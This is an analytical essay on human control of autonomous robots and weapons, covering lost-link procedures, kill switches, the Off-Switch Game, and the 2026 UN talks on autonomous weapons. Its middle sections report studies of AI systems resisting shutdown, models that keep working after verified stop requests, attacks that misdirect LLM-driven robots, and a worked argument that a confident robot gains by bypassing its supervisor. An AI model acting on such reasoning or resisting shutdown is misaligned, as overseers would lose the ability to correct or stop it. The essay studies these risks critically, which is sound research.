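One side of a long-running dispute holds that autonomy reduces human control, because the machine makes decisions that a person would otherwise make. Yang and colleagues report that robotics researchers have widely observed people feeling less in control of more autonomous robots. Their own survey of household robots only partly supports this. Participants felt 0.87 points less in control, on a five-point scale, of a robot they had programmed than of one they steered themselves, but autonomy made little difference when somebody else was in charge.

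In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed treating human control and computer automation as two separate scales rather than a trade-off, so that a good design can score high on both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the subject, sees a preview and can change the settings. An airbag scores high only on automation, since nobody could react in time to operate it, and a bicycle scores high only on human control. Liu and Xu, who cite Shneiderman, would let the risk of a task determine how much autonomy a machine gets. They would allow full autonomy in routine matters but leave the final decision to people where lives are at stake.

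In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) agree with the first side that control and autonomy conflict, but they would give up control rather than autonomy. They want "meaningful human command" to replace "meaningful human control" as the standard for military robots. Their model is *mission command*, in which an officer states a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and loses the speed that made the robot worth using.

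In one fictional example, a ground robot carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and orders the robot to report if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The robot tries to report it, but the message doesn't get through at first, so the robot takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander receives the message partway through and approves.

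Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success, but it also exposes a weakness in the proposal. The 5% limit was meant to bring the commander back into the decision, but once the link failed, the commander's approval came too late to affect it. A 7% detour with a casualty on board is easy to forgive, but it would not be easy to forgive a drone that went beyond its search area in the same way. Commanders would therefore need to specify beforehand which limits the robot may relax when it cannot report.

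A Mars rover doesn't fit well with the view that a robot's autonomy subtracts from human control. When Autonav began choosing which side of a rock to pass, the team lost that decision but could send the rover much farther in a day and still choose where it went. This fits the account of Chin and colleagues, who define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one.

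Shneiderman's view fits the rover well, since its driving is highly automated but people still set the route and check the results. Mars teams already practise something close to command, since they send orders and limits in advance. Both approaches work on Mars because the rover can measure many of its limits, such as tilt and slip, and can stop and wait for advice when it reaches one.

A jammed attack drone is a harder case, and the subtraction view is largely right about it. Jamming prevents the pilot from observing, correcting or stopping the drone, but the attack can continue unsupervised only because of the guidance software. Shneiderman's view is about how engineers might have built the drone differently. For example, a fibre-optic drone with tracking software could steer itself while its pilot kept a veto, as long as the cable stayed intact.

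Command seems most useful for the jammed drone, because orders given before launch don't need a link. A commander can set the area, the time and the type of target, and can require the drone to break off if it loses contact before locking on. But the drone can follow only limits that it can detect. It needs a working navigation system to detect that it has left the set area, and software that distinguishes civilians from soldiers to follow an order to spare civilians.

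Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to predict what an AI-enabled robot will do in every situation. They aim instead to shape its decisions through constraints and preferences, backed by testing and training. Commanders would therefore still set the task but be less able to foresee how the robot will carry it out. Limits set in advance can also lead to mistakes, as they did when the Patriot crew followed its rules of engagement and classification criteria and shot down a friendly aircraft.

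### Robots that report what they see

Better perception could make supervision easier, because a robot that interprets its surroundings can report more than its position. Hepworth and colleagues cite a model of transparency based on situation awareness, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014. In this model, a machine displays what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is. Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 with 30 people who used planning software to manage several unmanned vehicles. The participants performed better when the software showed more of its reasoning and uncertainty, and they took no longer to decide.

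For the Patriot crew, such a display might have shown that the Tornado's speed and descent only loosely matched those of a missile, or that the missing IFF reply was weak evidence. But an explanation from the same computer is not an independent check. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. The most effective designs encouraged people to check the output themselves. So a clear picture of the vehicle would probably help a drone operator more than the word "tank" and a percentage.

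People respond to signs of reliability, whether or not the signs are accurate. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing" as when it was "still undergoing testing". This would be sensible if the label were accurate, but in the experiment both kinds of adviser were right equally often.

Uncertainty estimates can also reduce the supervisor's load if the robots send requests only when their uncertainty is high. If that were true of one decision in five for the five drones in the earlier example, they would send 60 requests an hour instead of 300. Even if each of these harder cases took 30 seconds, the load would be only 0.5.

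The remaining 240 decisions an hour go ahead without a check, so safety depends on how often the drones' high-confidence decisions are wrong. If 1% are wrong, 2.4 mistakes an hour never reach the supervisor. The drones could also send the supervisor a random tenth of these decisions to estimate the error rate. At 15 seconds each, these checks would add 0.1 to the supervisor's load and, at a 1% error rate, include about one mistake every four hours.

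## Will a more capable robot still stop when told to?

A supervisor who notices a robot's mistake still has to stop the robot, and the attempt can fail in three ways. The stop command may not reach the robot, the robot may receive it too late to obey, or the robot's software may act against the command. Each failure needs a different remedy. A stronger radio, for example, won't help a drone that is already too close to a wall to brake.

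### When the command does not arrive

The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the US aviation regulator to air traffic controllers, defines *lost link* as the loss of the connection between an aircraft and its control station. Losing either the link that carries commands up to the aircraft or the one that carries reports of its condition down counts as lost link.

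*Lost-link behaviour* is what the robot's software then does. People choose it before the mission, and most choices are versions of four basic ones.

| Behaviour | What the robot does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hovers, circles or stands still | The battery may run out before the link returns |
| Return | Goes back to a chosen place | The robot may not know where it is |
| Land | Comes down where it is | There may be water or a crowd below |
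| Continue | Carries on with its task | Nobody can correct or stop it |

In PX4, a widely used autopilot program, operators set how long the software waits before it treats the link as lost and what it does next, according to the manual's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. By default, a drone holds its position for a few seconds before responding, which gives the operator time to notice and override the response. Operators can also tell the software to ignore a lost link, either always or in particular flight modes, so the option to continue without a link is not limited to military robots.

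The other behaviours need some perception. If a PX4 drone flying autonomously loses track of its position, it tries to return home, which requires knowing where it and its home are. If it can't return, it tries to land using a rougher local estimate of its position. If it doesn't have that estimate either, it simply descends.

A good lost-link procedure preserves one part of human control, the ability to foresee what the robot will do. The FAA wants each procedure to include at least a route, altitudes, places to circle and places where the aircraft can deliberately end its flight if it can't be recovered. Some aircraft automatically transmit the code 7400 when they lose their link, so that controllers can look up the procedure and keep other traffic away. The NASA study *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures* stresses predictability because controllers work by looking ahead for conflicts.

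A procedure only helps if the aircraft can carry it out. On 13 September 2009, American operators lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) reports that repeated attempts to regain control failed as the drone flew towards Tajikistan. A crewed F-15E fighter then fired a missile at it. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* adds that the drone hit a remote mountainside and that there were no reports of civilian injuries.

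In June 2015, a Predator drone lost the ability both to receive commands and to fly its fallback emergency route. A U.S. Air Force accident report concluded that leaking fuel caught fire and damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls.

### A weapon that flies on

A drone that has lost its link receives no signal whether its pilot wants it to continue or to stop, so it follows the same rule, chosen by its makers, in both cases. If the rule is to break off, a jammer next to the target will defeat every attack. If the rule is to continue, as drones with terminal guidance do after lock-on, nobody can call the drone back.

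Suppose 100 drones lose their links after locking on, and the pilots would have called off three of the attacks, perhaps because a civilian car had pulled up beside the target. Programming the drones to break off when they lose the link would prevent those three attacks, but also the 97 that the pilots wanted. An army that bought guidance software to defeat jamming will instead have its drones carry out all 100, deliberately giving up the ability to call off an attack once the link is lost.

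The longer a drone flies alone, the more control its operator gives up. A drone that steers itself only over the last 300 metres cannot be recalled for about 11 seconds, while one without an antenna, like those that flew at Zaporizhzhia, cannot be recalled after launch. Limits on flight time and area can shorten this period or confine the harm. Engineers can also make recall harder to jam, because a stop command contains far less information than video and a transmitter can repeat it many times. But a pilot who has lost the video may not know there is a reason to stop the drone.

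### When the command arrives too late

Even a robot that receives a command and obeys it needs room to stop. If it moves at speed v, receives the command after a delay t and then brakes with deceleration a, it travels a distance of

vt + v²/2a

A drone flying at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) with a delay of 2.5 seconds covers 69 metres before it starts to brake. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs another 77 metres to stop, for a total of about 147 metres. At half the speed, the total falls to 54 metres. The drone might swerve around an obstacle in less space, but only if its operator or software has identified a clear path.

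The PX4 manual uses the second half of this formula in its advice on geofences, which are virtual boundaries around a flying area. An ordinary geofence triggers a response only after the drone has crossed it, so a newer version of PX4 offers a second boundary inside the first. For a multi-rotor drone, the manual recommends a gap of at least v²/2a between the two, and more to allow for wind and errors in the estimated position.

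Perseverance has to be able to stop itself because, on Mars, the signal delay adds far more to a rover's stopping distance than braking does. With a 40-minute round trip, a rover averaging 93 metres an hour would travel 62 metres between photographing a hazard and getting a stop command, even if its radio were receiving throughout and someone on Earth responded at once.

Spacecraft use a more general version of this called *safe mode*. When onboard software detects a serious fault, it suspends the mission, switches off equipment it doesn't need, points any solar panels at the Sun, and waits for instructions. New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its planned Pluto flyby, after its main computer became overloaded. Signals took about four and a half hours each way, but engineers restored normal operation in time.

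A spacecraft coasting through empty space can safely wait, but waiting can lose the mission during a manoeuvre that has to happen on time, such as firing the engine to enter orbit around a planet. Engineers commonly set the software to continue that engine firing despite faults that would otherwise trigger safe mode, because a spacecraft that stopped to wait would fly past the planet. So whether a robot should stop by default depends on whether stopping leaves it, and everyone near it, safe.

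### Switches outside the software

A stop command normally goes through the software that runs the robot, so a fault in that software can block it. PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration* describes an emergency action that turns off all the flight controllers and sends preset signals to the motors and other devices, for example to release a parachute. An operator can trigger it from the ground, but the autopilot has to carry it out, so the parachute may not be released if the autopilot has frozen.

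An independent cut-off avoids this problem. It might be a separate receiver with its own battery, connected to a relay that cuts power to the motors. The main computer cannot prevent or delay the relay's opening. *System Considerations*, an extract from a US Navy manual, says that an unmanned aircraft without backup systems may need an independent termination system that a person can activate.

A separate receiver can still miss a jammed command. Engineers can instead design the relay to stay closed only while it receives a regular "keep going" signal. Jamming then stops the robot, but so does any radio dropout. This design might suit a ground robot in a factory, but it would make an attack drone useless near a jammer.

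Cutting the power also affects machines differently. A wheeled robot on level ground rolls to a halt, a legged robot may fall on somebody, and a drone falls to the ground. Because of this danger, PX4 disables termination at a geofence by default. If operators are afraid to use a cut-off, they have less control over the robot than its design suggests.

### When stopping conflicts with the goal

The failures described so far can all happen without software that weighs up whether to obey. Researchers have studied such software mainly in theory, starting from an argument that computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in 2008. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it cannot achieve the goal once somebody has switched it off. This applies even to a machine with no fear of death, as long as its program picks the actions most likely to achieve the goal.

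*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns the argument into a simple game between a person and a robot. The robot has a possible action and three choices: it can act at once, bypassing the person; propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off. The robot is designed to seek the best result for the person, but it is uncertain how good or bad the action would be.

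Let U be the action's value to the person, with zero for being switched off, and let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of that value. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first term is the expected result of waiting. The second is the better of acting at once and switching off.

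If the person always allows good actions and always stops bad ones, Δ is never negative, because waiting keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. The robot therefore gains nothing by disabling its switch, even if it calculates that the action is almost certainly good. If it assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes, waiting is strictly better. A switch that went off at random would give the robot no information about U, and the robot would never gain by leaving it in place.

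People make mistakes, which weakens the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch, since the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that

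Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) measures how strongly the person's permission responds to the action's real value, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when there is more uncertainty or the person is more discerning. It has less reason to wait when the expected benefit or loss is larger, because an unnecessary correction then loses more value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the robot has to learn the person's preferences from signals. If the person is imperfect, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

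### A simplified version with numbers

The following simplification of the game is not from the original paper, but it shows how the robot's confidence and the person's reliability trade off. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If it defers, the person allows a good action with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, so the expected value is

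10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10p − 10ε

If the robot's chance of being right, p, is above one half, acting is better than switching off. The robot then gains by deferring to a person only if the person's chance of being wrong, ε, is lower than its own, 1 − p.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who errs 20% of the time | Deferring pays if the person errs less than |
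|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 1% |

Better perception can therefore weaken a robot's reason to defer. A drone with a blurred camera might be 60% sure that a vehicle is a tank, while one with a sharper camera might be 90% sure. The first would defer to a person who was wrong up to 40% of the time, but the second would defer only to someone wrong up to 10% of the time, and a hurried or inattentive supervisor could easily be wrong more often. Waiting may also lose points. If the first drone's supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, deferring gains 3 points, so the drone would act at once if waiting lost more than 3.

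The result depends on how much harm a bad action does. If that harm is scored as 100 instead of 10, a robot that is 95% confident gains by deferring to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time, up from 5%. A designer can therefore preserve much of the incentive to defer by programming the robot to weigh serious harm heavily. To do so, the robot must recognise which actions could cause serious harm, which again depends on its perception.

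The simplification also treats the person's error rate, ε, as fixed, although the same camera could lower it by sending its picture to the person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the person and the machine see different things. If the machine sees everything the person sees, it never needs to defer. The machine can always defer if the person sees everything it sees, or if it can pass on its whole observation.

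In intermediate cases, even a person who reasons perfectly may not get to make the final decision. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant has code for deleting files that suits only one of two operating systems, one old and one new. Only the assistant knows which system the code suits, and only the person knows which one the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Computer runs | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
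|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without describing the code, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average value of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant doesn't ask about old code because running it has a good expected result, whereas a person on the old system would refuse it for fear that it was new.

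Garber and colleagues prove that giving people more information, or machines less, can sometimes make the machine defer less. Adding a limited channel for messages between them can do the same, so a robot that sends a short summary over a weak link will not necessarily defer more than one that sends nothing. The effect of information on deference is simple only in the extreme cases.

### What the game leaves out

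Current drones do not reason this way. When a PX4 drone loses its link, it follows the setting its operator chose, without estimating whether the operator is competent. It continues its mission only if somebody configured it to. The game is a warning about robots whose software weighs its own judgement against a person's, which most of today's robots do not do.

A robot may also be overconfident. Suppose a program estimates p at 0.95 but is right only 70% of the time, and its supervisor errs 10% of the time. The program calculates a value of 9 for acting and 8.5 for deferring, so it acts. The true values are 4 and 6, so it should have deferred. The game's case for bypassing a person holds only if the robot's estimate of its own reliability is accurate, and image recognition can give high scores to wrong answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard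 to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective because it asks too often.

The game also assumes that the robot can disable its off switch. A relay that the software cannot reach will cut the power whether or not the robot benefits from being switched off. Independent cut-offs therefore matter more as software becomes more capable. But a robot that can move and handle objects might physically interfere with a cut-off, so the designer has to consider what the robot's arms can reach as well as what its computer is connected to.

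Another limit of the original game, relevant to perception, is that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather more information and then decide for itself whether to act.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions the broader argument that machines will resist being switched off. Staying on may help a machine achieve one goal, but it can have others, such as respecting what people want, that may favour stopping. Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It says that, under six assumptions, a machine that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the machine cares only about outcomes and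 not about whether it tampered with the button. Designers could try to build machines that do care about tampering. Thorstad compares such a machine to a dog that would rather eat something revolting but drops it when asked.

### A robot dog and its critics

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026), a robot dog run by a language model acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

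The sample was small and the situation was staged. If the trials were independent, 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The simulated figure is more precise but depends on how closely the simulation matches reality. Neither figure is an estimate of how often robots would resist in ordinary use.

Ambiguous instructions may explain such behaviour. If a robot is ordered to finish a patrol and then sees somebody press a shutdown button, it has two conflicting instructions, and its software may prioritise the wrong one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, made this argument about an earlier Palisade experiment that didn't involve a robot. In that experiment, a language model was solving maths problems when it learned that asking for the next one would shut down its computer.

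According to Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 84% of trials when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Compliance rose to 100% of 1,000 trials when the team rewrote the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority over its maths task and to explain how to comply. It stayed at 100% when the team told the model that a newer one would replace it. A small replication published by BlueDot Impact found the same pattern in another model, whose resistance fell from about 15% to zero in 100 trials.

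Clearer wording worked less well on some models. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. Some interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. But Thorstad points out that most of the interference after such instructions came from one model, Grok 4, and that the strongest wording cut that model's rate to 2%.

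Google DeepMind did not test the robot dog, so its explanation applies to it only by analogy. Palisade Research reports that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the dog's resistance but did not eliminate it in simulation. The instructions may still have been unclear, or ambiguity may have been only part of the cause. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that a model might recognise that staying on helps with its task but still give more weight to a clear order. If so, clear orders would suppress the resistance without removing the reasoning behind it.

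A robot that keeps walking after being told to stop can injure a bystander just as badly whether it is confused or has calculated that it should continue. The cause matters more for prevention, because better instructions would fix confusion but might not fix a calculated preference for finishing the task.

Newer models stop more reliably when they can check who is giving the order. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models, operating as software agents, not robots, by inserting stop requests into their work. The models could verify a digital signature on each request. Across three sets of tasks, they failed to comply with between 0.8% and 3.6% of requests on average. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on a set of command-line tasks. When the models had no way to check signatures, Qwen's rate on those tasks was 47.5%, and Fable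 5's rose from zero to 23%.

Some models kept working even after confirming that a request to stop was genuine, and their stated reasons were often that the task came first or was nearly finished. A few treated a warning that the budget had almost run out as a reason to hurry, although it included an instruction to stop.

Biyani and colleagues also tested fake stop requests, which the models should have ignored. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 and Qwen for none. In general, the models that obeyed real requests most readily were also the easiest for an outsider to stop. A military robot has the same problem, because an enemy who can imitate its stop command can disable it. A digital signature on the command solves this only if the robot can check it quickly and reliably, and a lost or outdated key could make the robot reject its own operators' commands.

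Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* that outsiders can also misdirect robots run by language models into dangerous actions. They use a separate program to check each plan against safety rules before the robot carries it out. In tests that included deliberate attacks, this cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92% to below 2.5%. However, the program relies on the robot's own map of its surroundings, so it cannot protect a person the robot has failed to detect.

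## What limits do states and operators set on such robots?

Jamming, delay or a software fault can keep a stop command from working, so people's control over an armed robot depends heavily on the limits they set before launch. Operators can limit where it goes, how long it searches, what it may attack and when it must abort. Governments can require such limits, and in 2026 they argued at the United Nations over whether to make any of them binding.

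### Limits that travel with the robot

A limit works only if the robot can detect when it has reached that limit. For some limits the robot needs almost no perception, but for others it needs more than current drones have.

| Limit | Ability it mainly protects | What the robot has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Foreseeing, stopping | Elapsed time |
| Area | Foreseeing | Its own position |
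| Target type | Setting the task, foreseeing | What an object is |
| Number of attacks | Correcting | Its own attacks and those of its group |
| Conditions for aborting | Stopping | Anything from a lost link to an approaching child |

A time limit is the most dependable of the five because it needs only a clock. It also roughly limits the area, since a drone flying at 100 km/h in still air cannot get more than 17 km away in ten minutes. And it limits how many civilian objects the drone comes across, which is about

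n = ρwvt

where ρ is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, w the width of the strip that the camera covers, v the drone's speed and t the search time. With five vehicles per square kilometre and a strip 200 metres wide, the drone passes about 100 civilian vehicles in an hour but only 17 in ten minutes. If its software mistakenly flags 2% of them, as in the earlier example, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% in an hour and 29% in ten minutes.

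An area limit requires the drone to determine its position, which is hard when jamming blocks satellite navigation. If the drone relies on estimates of its own movement and its speed estimate is off by one metre per second, its position will be off by 600 metres after ten minutes. Operators can allow for this by drawing the boundary 600 metres further in, much as Perseverance's software enlarges keep-out zones. They also need to know who is inside the boundary, and that information goes out of date during a long search.

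Limits on target type depend on the robot recognizing targets, which it can misidentify. The Red Cross recommends that a treaty restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are military however they are used (ICRC, 2026). A camera has a better chance of judging these targets correctly. A bridge or a petrol station can become a lawful target through its use, but its appearance may not show that, so the rule would bar autonomous weapons from attacking it.

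A one-way attack drone can make only one attack, so a limit on the number of attacks matters mainly for groups. If the software mistakes one model of delivery van for an army truck, 20 drones released together could hit 20 vans. If the crew releases two drones and checks the results before sending more, the drones will destroy at most two vans before the crew can catch the error. This requires someone who can see the results, and drones that share a limit need radio contact with one another.

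Conditions for aborting replace a stop command that may never reach the drone. A drone can easily detect that its link failed before it locked on, or that its time has run out, but detecting that a civilian has walked up to the target is much harder. The rule must also cover what the drone does when smoke hides the scene. A drone told to attack unless it detects a civilian will go ahead, while one told to attack only if it can confirm that nobody is there will break off. A drone that breaks off then needs somewhere safe to take its explosives.

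None of these five limits helps people observe the robot. A drone without a transmitter could comply with all of them, but its crew might never find out what it hit.

### The American directive and the Russian position

The Pentagon's main rule on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". American officials have explained that the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon, and that judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon can be enough. So the directive doesn't require a person in the loop for each strike.

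Its more specific demands resemble the limits above. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or request input from an operator. The armed services must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and operators need clear procedures for switching it on and off.

Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Each time, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon, but one of the under secretaries is different for the second decision. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

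Several kinds of weapons are exempt from senior review. Weapons that attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected are exempt because they count as semi-autonomous, and this would cover most drones with terminal guidance. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks are also exempt if they target equipment, such as incoming missiles, and not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify, even though the Patriot's record in 2003 is among the best evidence that supervision can fail.

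Russia also endorses human control but would let each state decide on its forms and methods. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records a Russian delegate taking this position and calling human control an important element in complying with the laws of war. He saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm. The United States made a similar argument in 2018.

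Neither the American nor the Russian government promises that a person will approve every strike. The American directive names the officials who must approve a weapon and describes what they must check, so critics can ask whether they checked it, but the Russian statement gives outsiders no procedure to compare with practice.

### What the experts agreed in September

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group adopted its non-binding report on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

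The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described the weapons concerned as systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those steps. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on the last evening that under the revised paragraph a system's purpose was irrelevant and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". On that reading, a software update could turn a guided drone into an autonomous weapon without changing any of its parts. France and the United States listed the review of modified weapons among the unfinished questions.

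The delegates also disagreed about wording that excludes a weapon from the description if people have chosen its target or "the specific group of targets". Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and the Red Cross wanted "group of specific targets" instead. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, by a campaigner who attended, explains Pakistan's worry that an army could call everyone who matched a profile, such as people carrying long objects, a specific group. The original wording was kept, but the chair put on record that it means a group that the attackers themselves have identified, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the machine chooses. His reading would address most of Pakistan's worry if governments accept it, and Colombia has asked that future work build on it.

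The chair's reading does not cover a drone in Ukraine that only follows a tank its pilot has marked. It does cover a Molniya drone that attacks the first warehouse it finds, because the crew has chosen only a category of target.

States also disagreed over whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". Egypt argued that control means little without judgement, so putting control first could let a state comply just by fitting a safety device. The United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea preferred control first, and they prevailed. Ireland and Norway then secured a sentence stating that, however people exercise control, "human beings need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary to ensure compliance" with the laws of war, and must carry those measures out. OhmyNews gives the examples of limiting where and when a drone operates,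 and making sure that it can stop if civilians appear. The sentence that Ireland and Norway secured makes people responsible for choosing the limits but doesn't specify any.

The text is weaker on foreseeing what a weapon will do. ICRC (2026), a working paper for the session, supported two paragraphs of the draft. One prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The other required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version dropped all four terms, along with references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The chair pointed out that the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use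 and expected effects. Brazil objected that the report fails to recognise the existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

Some cuts came from the awkward status of the text. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records why the chair removed one paragraph, which Austria said dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened states' existing duties, so the chair left the paragraph for possible future negotiations.

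### Two more years

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ended early the next morning. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing the conference president, that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. The Turkish news channel Anews reports that a binding protocol is one of the options.

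Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations immediately. Several of them had given their reasons in September. Austria feared that each country would otherwise interpret the law in its own way, and argued that more discussion would not resolve the questions still open after three years. New Zealand wanted lasting common obligations. Brazil and Mexico thought the technology was moving too fast for states to wait. Panama doubted that another round of the same debate was worth paying for, and suggested meeting for at most five days if the mandate stayed the same.

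The US delegate proposed a mandate of several years, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, arguing that the group still had to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that the United States and Russia both consider existing law sufficient. Russia also insists on keeping the subject within this convention, where it can block any decision.

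The Red Cross wanted an immediate mandate for a binding treaty that included its proposed bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. It contrasted autonomous weapons, which can be unpredictable, with a bullet, whose path a shooter can foresee. The restriction of targets to inherently military objects fits that argument, because it removes the cases where a lawful choice depends most on context.

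Support for a treaty has grown much faster than agreement on one. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 countries in favour of new law when the previous review conference failed to start negotiations. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. In a UN General Assembly committee that October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate, and in November the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty. Under a consensus rule, this support adds political pressure but cannot outvote the states that object.

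Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Singapore's delegate stated the main objection in September, that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build the weapons stayed out. But waiting for those states gives them control over the timetable. A treaty without them could still bind its members and might make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not require Russia to change the software in its Molniya drones.

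### Why armies match each other

Suppose two armies jam each other's radio links, and both program their drones to break off when the link fails. If one army lets its drones fly on, its attacks get past the other's jammers while its own jammers still stop the other's drones. The second army gains from the same change whether or not the first has made it, so each has a reason to give up the ability to recall its drones. Once both have done so, the advantage is gone and neither can call off an attack.

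The spread of terminal guidance in Ukraine fits this pattern. Mistrust strengthens the pattern, because an army cannot easily check how the enemy has programmed its drones. Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that nothing in the report would require states to share source code or training data, which inspectors would probably need.

However, the reasoning assumes that flying on always helps. Let b be the benefit to an army of an attack it wants and h the cost to it of one it doesn't want. If a share u of the attacks are unwanted, flying on pays when

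(1 − u)b > uh

In the earlier example of 100 drones that lost their links after lock-on, the pilots would have called off three attacks. Letting the drones continue is therefore worthwhile unless an unwanted attack does more than about 32 times as much harm as a wanted one does good (97/3). If a drone picks its own targets in a place where only a third of the flagged vehicles are military, using it is worthwhile only if an unwanted attack does less than about half as much harm as a wanted one does good. An army that takes civilian deaths seriously would ground that drone, even if its enemy flew similar ones.

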